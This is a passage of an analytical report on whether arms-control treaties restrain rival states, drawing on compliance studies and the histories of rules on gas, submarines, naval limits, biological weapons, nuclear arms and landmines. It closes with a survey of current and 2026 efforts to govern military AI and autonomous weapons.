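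But forty cases in two centuries might also mean that the United States rarely makes inconvenient commitments. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this objection to the whole argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply so well because they agree only to what they would have done anyway.

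Downs and colleagues call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. A deeper treaty usually makes cheating more tempting, so states need a stronger threat to deter it. In one of their examples, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of a trade war lasting two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut in tariffs. Even the threat of a permanent trade war can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

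Cold War arms control gives their argument some support. The first SALT agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly its existing level. SALT II required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War required much more, and states cheated on it unambiguously. One Japanese cruiser, for example, was 20 per cent larger than announced.

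Later treaties fit the theory less well. The agreement that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and the START agreement on strategic weapons were both deep, yet neither provided for punishing violations. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so fast that nobody can say what Moscow would have done without them. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so the reply also makes their theory harder to refute.

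The two camps disagree less about enforcement than they seem to. Downs and colleagues suspect that individual states often punish violations most effectively, and they don't insist on a central authority. They object to the idea that demanding rules can survive on persuasion and good administration alone. A demanding rule on military AI would therefore need a credible threat behind it, even if the threat came only from the rival.

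### The selection problem

Besides choosing which rules to write, as in the orchestra story, states choose which treaties to sign, and this creates a related problem. If cooperative governments are more likely to join a treaty, its members will behave better than outsiders even if the treaty has no effect on their behavior.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examines this problem using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for international trade and other current transactions. The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year. Signatories imposed restrictions in 26 per cent of their observations, compared with 76 per cent for non-signatories. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons took account of economic conditions and still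 found that signatories were up to 27 per cent less likely to impose restrictions.

Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. If sick people take it and healthy people don't, comparing the two groups reveals little about whether the drug works. In the IMF data, countries changed their behaviour before they signed. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, and from then on they behaved much like countries that had already signed. The IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had removed most of their restrictions.

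Some reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, are hard to measure. Von Stein therefore estimates the decision to sign and the decision to impose restrictions together, so that she doesn't mistake hidden causes of both for effects of the treaty. She concludes that the legal promise did little by itself to constrain governments.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and make it harder for them to change their minds later. They also argue that von Stein's method relies on strong statistical assumptions. Simmons later acknowledged that every method for dealing with the problem is highly imperfect. Evidence from payment restrictions is also of limited use for understanding war, where the gain from breaking a rule can be far greater.

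### Compliance in war

Morrow, who wrote *Order within Anarchy*, offers more direct evidence from 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. In the dataset he built with Jo (Morrow and Jo 2006), each observation records how one state treated one enemy on one of nine issues, such as prisoners of war. Germany's treatment of British prisoners in the Second World War and Britain's treatment of German prisoners therefore count separately, so researchers can compare each side's conduct with its enemy's. They recorded several aspects of compliance, including the quality of the evidence, and combined them into one measure.

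*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, an analysis of these data, found that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, while ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. Morrow interprets a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to comply. That signal may be useful to an enemy even if the treaty itself adds no restraint. An enemy can infer little about what a dictatorship will do from its signature.

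Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Morrow and Jo think this is because a treaty clarifies which acts are violations. Citing Morrow's work, Lamberth and Scharre report that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and quote his conclusion that "Unilateral restraint is rare." Democracies were somewhat slower to abandon a treaty that their enemy had broken.

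States also complied better when individual soldiers had fewer opportunities to break the rules. A frightened soldier can shoot a prisoner without orders, but he can't start a chemical war alone. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) found that states complied well with rules on chemical weapons, unevenly with rules on prisoners, and poorly with limits on attacking civilians.

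The selection problem still affects these findings, since the states that ratified were not a random sample. Two enemies may also behave alike because they are fighting the same brutal war, not because each is responding to the other. Germany had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but Chilton notes in *Gaming the Laws of War* that it treated prisoners very differently on its western and eastern fronts in the Second World War. The Soviet Union had not ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, which fits Morrow's argument, but Nazi racial ideology would probably have made the eastern front murderous even if it had.

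Morrow's results suggest that if China or Russia signed a rule with the United States, its signature would be weak evidence of good intentions. Joint ratification might still help by making violations easier to identify and answer. But *Order within Anarchy* finds that violations tend to come early in a war, so a state that waits for proof of its enemy's conduct may be harmed before it responds.

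### Applying this to AI

Suppose two armies agree that a person must approve every strike. After a drone attack, the victim can examine the wreckage but may not be able to tell whether anyone approved the target. It could miss a violation or retaliate for one that never happened. The rule might also burden the armies unequally. An army whose enemy can jam its radio links would lose many drones if each had to wait for approval, so it might prefer to drop the rule even if the enemy did too. This is one of the cases where Posner expects reciprocity to fail.

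Reciprocity is more promising where militaries can observe each other's conduct. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous ships behave near other vessels, including how armed ships signal that they are about to use force. A captain can see whether an approaching ship keeps its distance without knowing how its software works.

The same lack of evidence weakens reputation as a restraint, because a government can deny that a machine chose the target. Stigma is also hard to attach to "AI", which covers everything from logistics software to target selection. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a ban on AI would be less clear than a ban on gas. They also worry that people could fear AI less if they believe it has superhuman precision. If *Atomic Aversion* is a guide, revulsion at autonomous weapons would weaken if they clearly outperformed the alternatives. Stigma may work better against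 a narrow use that few armies want, such as letting a machine launch nuclear weapons.

The nuclear taboo covers only the use of nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. For such technologies, they say, the only arrangement among many states with a strong precedent combines limits on who may have the technology with norms about its use. Everyone would notice a nuclear explosion, but an army could let an AI system make its decisions without outsiders knowing.

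This matters especially for frontier AI, where training a system at all may be the dangerous step. A limit on training compute could be a clear line because it would be a number. But a rival's restraint would do little to reassure other states unless they could find out how much compute it was using.

Domestic law and training can restrain a state even when its rival can't see a violation. A government's own lawyers and engineers can inspect its software and refuse to approve a weapon that breaks the rules. Software might also solve the problem of undisciplined soldiers, because an army can build the same limit into every drone. But the government could remove that limit with one update. Its rival could not see the features that made a weapon legal, just as the Soviet Union could not during the American missile defence tests.

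Some restraints may not need a rival's cooperation. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that an army benefits from requiring human approval for lethal force, whatever its enemy does, because a system that escalates without permission endangers its owner first. He says the same of channels for governments to talk when an automated system raises an alarm. He contrasts both with a pause in frontier AI, which a state would regret if its rival secretly carried on.

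Amir's case is strongest for crisis channels, which require little of a state and leave its army's weapons unchanged. A channel works only if the rival answers, but the rival has the same reason to want one. Requiring human approval for every lethal strike is a harder case because, if Ferguson is right about drone swarms, it could cause an army to lose the battle. A commander who fears losing more than he fears his own machines will want to know whether the enemy is also waiting for human approval.

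## What happened to earlier weapons rules when rivals had reason to break them?

Long before they had AI, armies and governments had to guess whether rivals would obey limits on poison gas, submarines, battleships, germ weapons, nuclear missiles and landmines. Some of these limits survived a world war without inspectors, while others lapsed in peacetime despite having them.

### Poison gas

In 1899, at a conference in The Hague, governments promised not to use projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. They did not arrange to check one another's arsenals, but victims would certainly recognize a gas attack.

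French troops threw tear gas grenades within weeks of the start of the First World War, to little effect. Germany fired 3,000 shells of irritant at the British in October 1914 and 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians the following January. Neither attack achieved anything, and in January the cold turned the gas liquid. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the enemy trenches. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French troops.

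Britain and France protested that Germany had broken international law. Germany replied that the declaration covered only gas fired in projectiles. This defence fit the canisters but hardly excused the earlier shells. Within months the British were releasing chlorine too, and both sides soon fired gas from artillery. By the end of the war they had developed 21 poisonous agents and fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead.

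Germany used gas first partly because nobody yet knew how little it would achieve. By the spring of 1915 all the armies were desperate to break the stalemate, and a new weapon might have done it. Germany also feared that France would use gas first. False reports in American newspapers of a French gas shell may have fed that fear.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but it allowed states to make and store them and provided for no inspections. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy broke it, so for them it was in effect a promise not to use gas first.

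The protocol largely held between the great powers in the Second World War. The Americans, British, Germans and Soviets each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, but none used much gas on the battlefield. Japan used some gas against China, which had no chemical weapons. Germany murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust, but CNAS notes that it never used gas against a power that could retaliate in kind.

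Despite this restraint, leaders still saw gas as a weapon they might use. Britain planned to use it if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan. But they had learned in the previous war that troops with protective equipment could survive gas and that an enemy would answer with gas of its own, so using it would have made the war more horrible without winning it.

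The economist Thomas Schelling thought "no gas" was an unusually easy limit for enemies to recognise, whereas "some gas" would have left them guessing how much, where and against whom. Governments could also keep gas in central stores, so a junior officer was unlikely to start a chemical war by mistake. Governments could not control bomber crews in this way, as the mistaken bombing of London showed.

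The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further. It banned making and storing chemical weapons, and it set up an inspectorate. By 2022 the inspectors had verified the destruction of 99 per cent of declared stocks. Yet Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria used chemical weapons both before and after it joined the convention, often against civilians. His victims had no gas to retaliate with and little protection against it. Iraq had used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s, before the convention existed.

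### Submarines

Under the old law of naval warfare, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but before sinking a merchant ship it had to stop and search the ship and get the crew to safety. A submarine had to surface to do this, and even an unarmed merchant ship could then ram it. The submarine also had no room for another crew.

German submarines mostly respected the law at the start of the First World War. But Britain had armed many of its merchant ships. It assured the United States that these ships would never fire first, while instructing their captains to fire on any submarine that was clearly pursuing them. Captains were also ordered to ram submarines on the surface, so a submarine commander who followed the law risked his boat.

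After Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, Germany announced in February 1915 that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. In May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. The United States protested, and after another sinking Germany ordered its captains not to sink passenger ships without first giving warning and providing for the crew. Attacks became less frequent for a while. Germany returned to unrestricted submarine warfare in January 1917, hoping to end the stalemate, and the United States declared war in April.

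Pressure from the United States, a powerful neutral, restrained Germany for a time, as the argument from reputation predicts. It stopped working when German leaders thought they could gain more from the attacks than they would lose by provoking Washington.

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed banning submarines. France and others refused, saying the problem was how navies used them. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 restated the old rule that a submarine must warn a merchant ship and provide for its crew before sinking it, but did not address the danger that following the rule posed to the submarine.

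On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered the German navy to obey the rule against attacking merchant ships without warning. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and ships could now report a submarine's position by radio. Within weeks, Germany was permitting attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped or sailed without lights near Britain. Hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, a practice the US government had condemned as inhumane in 1915.

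These rules required submarines to give up stealth, their main advantage. The rules failed, as Posner would expect when a state loses more by obeying a rule than it gains from its enemy's restraint. Better inspection would not have prevented this, because everyone could already see that submarines were sinking merchant ships.

### Battleships

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their largest warships to avoid a ruinously expensive arms race. For every five tons of these ships that Britain or the United States could have, Japan could have three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. The treaty also limited the size and guns of individual ships.

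The treaty did not provide for verification. CNAS suggests that negotiators may have assumed they could watch one another's shipyards. That assumption was reasonable for counting battleships, which took years to build in the open, but outsiders could not so easily judge a ship's exact weight. Japan later exploited this weakness with its oversized cruiser.

The treaty set no total tonnage for cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so navies could still compete in those. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on limits for them, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 set some. Japan had long resented having a smaller allowance than the United States. It walked out of talks to renew the treaties and let them expire in 1936.

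Britain, France and the United States then signed a new treaty among themselves, with an "escalator clause" that would raise their limits if Japan stayed out, so they wouldn't have to hold back while Japan built freely. The outbreak of war in 1939 ended what remained of the limits.

The naval treaties restrained the great powers for fourteen years, despite some cheating. They failed because Japan was no longer willing to accept the inferior position they gave it, and it left openly. More accurate inspection of its cruisers could not have made Japan renew the treaty.

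### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The great powers had already lived with a ban on using them since 1925. But the new convention forbade work in laboratories and factories, which is much harder for outsiders to see than the use of a weapon in battle.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was building a huge, secret second-generation biological weapons programme when it joined the convention, and the programme continued into the 1990s.

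The Soviet Union had little reason to fear exposure. Wan and colleagues point out that a state can develop biological agents on civilian equipment, so a weapons laboratory need not look unusual. Rivals could not easily establish that the Soviet Union was cheating, so it did not have to fear an immediate response in kind. In a repeated game, many periods would have passed before rivals detected the cheating.

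CNAS still counts the convention among the most successful weapons agreements, while acknowledging violations. That judgment is much easier to defend if success means that the superpowers did not fight each other with biological weapons than if it means that members kept their promise not to make them. The Soviet Union broke that promise on a vast scale for about two decades.

Governments later tried to add a verification protocol, but major powers blocked it in 2001, according to Wan and colleagues. The convention remains in force without one.

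### Nuclear limits

The United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites and other intelligence to check each other's compliance with the SALT agreements and the ABM Treaty of the 1970s, and this affected what they chose to limit. The first SALT agreement froze the number of missile launchers because they were easier to count by satellite than the warheads on top of the missiles.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 followed the same logic. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. A ban on only the nuclear versions would have required each side to find out which warhead was on each of the other's missiles.

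The INF Treaty also let inspectors visit missile sites. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked alike from outside, the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. Their warheads were arranged differently, so they gave off different neutron patterns. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built a radiation detector that could tell the two apart without disrupting the missile force much. START, signed in 1991, extended inspection to long-range nuclear forces and cut their numbers.

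The first satellite-monitored agreements came in the middle of the Cold War. This seems to conflict with Wan and colleagues' conclusion that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable. The two sides could begin with limits that needed little trust, and inspections may later have created some of the trust that deeper cuts required.

Most of these agreements have since ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty with Russia in 2002 because it wanted defences against missiles from North Korea and Iran, two countries the treaty did not bind. It did not leave because of Russian cheating.

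The INF Treaty ended over both cheating and the missiles of countries it did not bind. From 2007 Russia complained that the treaty did not restrict China, and American strategists also worried about Chinese missiles. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty by testing a forbidden missile. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. Russia did not return to compliance. Both countries suspended the treaty in early 2019, and the United States withdrew later that year.

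New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight. Its verification had already broken down. Inspectors had made no visits since 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Wan and colleagues report that the expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades.

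Verification reassured each government that its rival was not secretly gaining a lead, but it could not make either want to stay in a treaty. The ABM and INF treaties both lost support partly because they constrained only two states when others also had missiles. Any successor to New START faces the same problem with China, whose nuclear arsenal is growing.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

A 1980 agreement allowed armies to use landmines but set rules for keeping civilians away from them, such as marking minefields with signs or fences. Many armies ignored the rules. By the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries, and they were killing thousands of civilians.

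In 1995, campaigners asked for a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or touches them. Only 14 governments supported it, and the negotiations required unanimity, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. Members may not use, make, store or transfer the mines. The treaty has no routine inspections, but members must report on the destruction of their stocks.

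The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions followed a similar route. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Wan and colleagues attribute the breakthrough to how governments negotiated. The governments agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting so that no state had a veto, and brought campaign groups into the talks.

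The United States, Russia and China joined neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Members still removed more than 53 million anti-personnel mines from their arsenals. There were also signs that the treaties influenced non-members. In 2014 the United States promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. It also changed its policy on cluster munitions.

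The mine ban treaty appears not to have restrained some other countries outside it. Russia had used at least seven types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine by June 2022, according to Human Rights Watch. The latest Landmine Monitor, an annual study by the campaign against mines, lists the United States as a possible recent user. According to *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an AFP report on the study carried by Boursorama, mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. Of the victims whose status was known, 84 per cent were civilians.

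Ukraine, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty, was fighting Russia, which had never joined. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2022 that it had no credible information of Ukrainian government forces using anti-personnel mines since 2014. If that is right, Ukraine kept the rule against using them through eight years of conflict, which reciprocity alone can't easily explain. But in July 2025 its parliament voted to suspend the treaty for the duration of the war. Landmine Monitor (2025) calls the attempted suspension unlawful. Boursorama reports that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, including 3D-printed ones that it drops from drones.

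Five other members have left altogether: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. These were the first withdrawals from the treaty and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025.

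All five border Russia. RBC's *Какие страны вышли из конвенции по противопехотным минам* quotes Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, as saying that his country faced no immediate military threat but had a long border with a state outside the treaty and had seen how Russia fought. It also quotes a reply from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, who said that governments wrote such treaties mainly for wartime, so keeping them in peace and dropping them when danger appears seriously undermines humanitarian law.

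The exits support the sceptical argument, because these governments decided it was too risky to keep restricting themselves while Russia did not. But the treaty still has about 162 members, including Norway, which also borders Russia, and Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict. The cluster munitions ban has also kept most of its members. As of 2022, no member had used the weapons, though ICBL-CMC, the campaign for both bans, has since reported calls for Mali, a member, to investigate alleged use.

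Leaving a treaty doesn't immediately restore the forbidden weapon. Members of the landmine treaty must give six months' notice before they leave. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, reports that Finland plans to buy a million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028. Finland is therefore still restrained to some extent after its departure because its old stocks were destroyed.

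### An explanation of success and failure

Lamberth and Scharre argue that arms control works best when states find it both desirable and feasible. They also wrote the CNAS study, so the two works don't independently support the theory. Both draw on earlier lists of factors by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who likewise put a weapon's effectiveness first.

Governments have more reason to want controls on a weapon when it has little military value or seems especially horrible. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes painful wounds or harms civilians, but it may also alarm governments because it threatens to start a war or upset the political order. During the First World War, for example, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that enemy troops would torture and kill any soldier caught with one.

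Feasibility depends on whether the line is clear, whether armies can actually keep to it, whether they can see if others are doing so, and how many states need to agree. Applied roughly to the histories above, these factors look like this:

| Rule | Military value of what it restricted | Clear line? | States whose restraint mattered most | Could rivals see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
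| Hague gas declaration | Unknown, possibly high | Yes, with a loophole | The main European powers | Yes | Collapsed in the First World War |
| Geneva gas protocol | Limited against prepared troops | Yes | The warring powers | Yes | Mostly held in the Second World War |
| Submarine rules | High | Blurred by armed merchant ships | The main naval powers | Yes | Collapsed soon after war began |
| Naval limits | High | Yes | Five | Partly | Lasted fourteen years |
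| Biological Weapons Convention | Uncertain | Yes | Many | Hardly | The Soviet Union cheated in secret |
| US–Soviet nuclear limits | Very high | Complicated | Two | Mostly | Lasted for years or decades, then mostly ended |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Higher near a hostile border | Yes | Many | Use more easily than storage | Five members left |

The gas cases fit the theory well. Soldiers were horrified by gas in 1915, but their armies used it anyway. By 1939 leaders had a better idea of its military value, and both sides held back. Horror at gas grew between the wars, but that alone can't explain the change. The submarine rules also fit, because they restricted a valuable weapon and navies could not obey them safely.

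Limits on nuclear weapons lasted for decades even though the weapons have enormous military value. CNAS points out that the treaties involved only two states and applied in peacetime. It also mattered that they left each side with a large arsenal. A government may give up its thousandth missile much more readily than its first, so breaking a particular limit can bring little benefit even when the weapon itself is valuable.

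The Geneva Protocol shows that a rule can hold without formal verification. It banned only the use of gas, and both an attack and any retaliation would have been obvious. States did not have to prove that they had no gas, which would have been far harder. The Biological Weapons Convention went further and banned stockpiles, which states could hide, without providing a good way to find them.

The ban on expanding bullets is harder to explain. These bullets flatten inside the body, and police forces use them because they are better at stopping a person and less likely to pass through and hit someone behind. The 1899 ban has no verification and covers a useful weapon, yet armies have mostly kept to it. CNAS suggests that the ban benefited from the earlier one on exploding bullets, and says that such prohibitions are not always logical. Armies may also have complied because a more damaging bullet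 rarely decides a war.

The ABM and New START treaties had means of verification and ended anyway. The theory can partly explain this by the number of states involved, because agreements made for two powers came under strain as other powers became more important. But this also means a treaty can start under favourable conditions and lose them through no fault in its design.

The Mine Ban Treaty is a partial exception to the claim that arms limits work better with fewer states. Its members did not need every great power to join, because each mine they destroyed could spare a civilian whatever Russia did. A limit on Britain's battleships, however, would have endangered Britain if Japan had ignored it. The number of states matters most when each holds back only because the others do. Finland's position became more like Britain's as war with Russia became easier to imagine.

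### The limits of historical evidence

Six histories cannot show how likely a new rule is to succeed, because they are famous cases and states wrote the rules under different political conditions for very different weapons. The theory also has about as many factors as there are cases, so someone can usually find a factor that explains each result. For example, they can attribute one rule's failure to the weapon's military value, then explain why another rule on a valuable weapon held by pointing to its clarity or the small number of states involved.

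A weapon's military value is especially hard to judge without looking at the outcome. When armies refrain from using a weapon, historians may later conclude that it was not very useful. The plans for gas in the Second World War are better evidence because leaders made them before knowing how the war would end. They show that commanders expected gas to be useful in some circumstances, but not how close they came to ordering its use.

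Lamberth and Scharre treat success as a spectrum, which makes sense for rules that work imperfectly, but people can still disagree about what counts as success. The Biological Weapons Convention might be a success to someone concerned about war between the superpowers and a failure to someone concerned about stockpiles. CNAS also accepts that a rule can fail when conditions are favourable, so one failure can't disprove the theory.

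The six histories also influenced one another, so they are not independent tests of the same idea. Experience of gas in the First World War affected its use in the Second, and CNAS thinks the landmine ban probably helped produce the cluster munitions ban. Wan and colleagues studied a much larger collection, which avoids relying on a few famous examples. However, it does not record whether states complied, so it cannot settle how much difference inspectors make.

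A list of treaties leaves out the rules that governments never wrote because they expected them to fail. Russia proposed a submarine ban in 1899, for instance, and other states rejected it. Looking only at the treaties that exist may therefore make restraint seem easier than it is. But it may also make restraint seem harder than it is, because states sometimes hold back tacitly, without a treaty.

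New technology makes prediction harder still. The Hague delegates foresaw that gas would be a problem but banned only one way of delivering it. CNAS concludes that early bans do better when they cover a weapon's purpose rather than technical details that may change, as the ban on lasers designed to blind people does. That would help close loopholes like the one Germany used when it released gas from canisters. But it would not remove the temptation Germany felt in 1915, when it had a new weapon, an enemy that might use it first, and no reliable idea of what it could do.

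## Which rules cover military AI now, and do they restrain anyone?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. Armies that use it still have to obey the general laws of war, and some governments have added national policies, declarations and verbal understandings. Nearly all of these allow weapons that choose their own targets, so an army can automate a great deal without breaking any of them.

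### The laws of war

An army that uses AI has the same legal duties as one that doesn't. It may attack only combatants and military objectives, and it must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Commanders must also do what is feasible to check that a target is what they think it is. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of each new weapon. The United States has not joined, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

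No outside inspector checks these reviews, and governments rarely publish them. If soldiers break the law, their own military courts may try them. The International Criminal Court can also prosecute war crimes, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members, so it can usually try their soldiers only for crimes committed on a member's territory.

The major military powers agree that the laws of war cover AI but disagree about whether those laws are enough. At a UN meeting in Geneva in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that autonomous weapons had big advantages. He wanted each state to decide how humans should control these weapons. Austria's delegate warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Both statements appear in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review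 Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### American policy and the declarations that followed

The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

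The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise appropriate judgment by choosing where and when a weapon may search for tanks. Some systems need no senior review, such as operator-supervised guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A rival has little reason to rely on the directive, because the Pentagon can rewrite it and conducts the reviews internally.

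In 2023 the United States took a similar approach abroad with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse the declaration promise to review whether weapons are legal, train the people who use them, test the systems, and keep the ability to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty governments have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The declaration has no legal force and provides no way to check whether governments keep their promises.

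A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced similar texts. The United States and China, whose restraint matters most to each other, both endorsed the first, a general call to action from The Hague in 2023. About sixty countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024. Neither country endorsed the 2026 text in A Coruña, and the number of signatories fell to 35 of the 85 countries attending, according to Reuters. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among those that signed.

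### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' written accounts of the meeting include this. They arranged no checks, and an outsider could hardly inspect a launch system closely enough to confirm who or what makes the decision. But as the US commission on AI argued, such a statement may help even if nobody can verify it.

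A year later, the UN General Assembly voted on a broader demand, that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine.

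These votes are poor evidence that the six want machines to decide on nuclear launches. The United States, Britain and France had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution covered whole communications systems and tied its demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, a goal that nuclear powers often resist in UN texts. But the votes do show that states which accept a narrow promise between rivals may refuse a wider one written by other countries.

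The Assembly also voted by 167 to five, with five abstentions, for a resolution on military AI in general that committed states only to informal exchanges. The United States and Russia were again among the opponents. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes their opposition at the committee stage.

### The Geneva talks

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members whose protocols restrict weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of using this rule to prevent negotiations on a binding treaty.

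Between 2024 and 2026 a group of government experts met formally for 30 days under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch. On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on "elements" for a possible instrument. In den Bosch told a later UN meeting that these include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control to ensure that attacks are legal, and measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life. Users must also be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

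The experts' agreement on the text did not make it law, because their mandate was to write these elements "without prejudging" what kind of instrument would contain them. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. The Austrian ambassador Alexander Kmentt (2026) had already observed, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium*, that by concentrating on the laws of war, the talks had neglected the spread of these weapons, their effect on peace and security, and human rights law. A weapon could therefore satisfy every element in the text and still make war more likely.

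CCW members held a review conference from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. The Associated Press reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. It then blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR. Delegates kept negotiating informally to get around the veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

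Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting that it be binding. In September China had welcomed the experts' report and called for a mandate that everyone could accept, which left unclear whether it wanted binding rules.

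On Saturday the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A group of experts will report in 2028 and recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of binding rules had softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

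Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". She stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But she was disappointed that procedural disputes had kept the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said governments had only put off the problem for another two years.

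Both readings have some basis. Governments have moved from listing elements of an instrument to writing one, with a deadline. But Russia and the United States gave up very little, since either can still block a binding text in 2028. The conference has added no rule that armies must follow before then.

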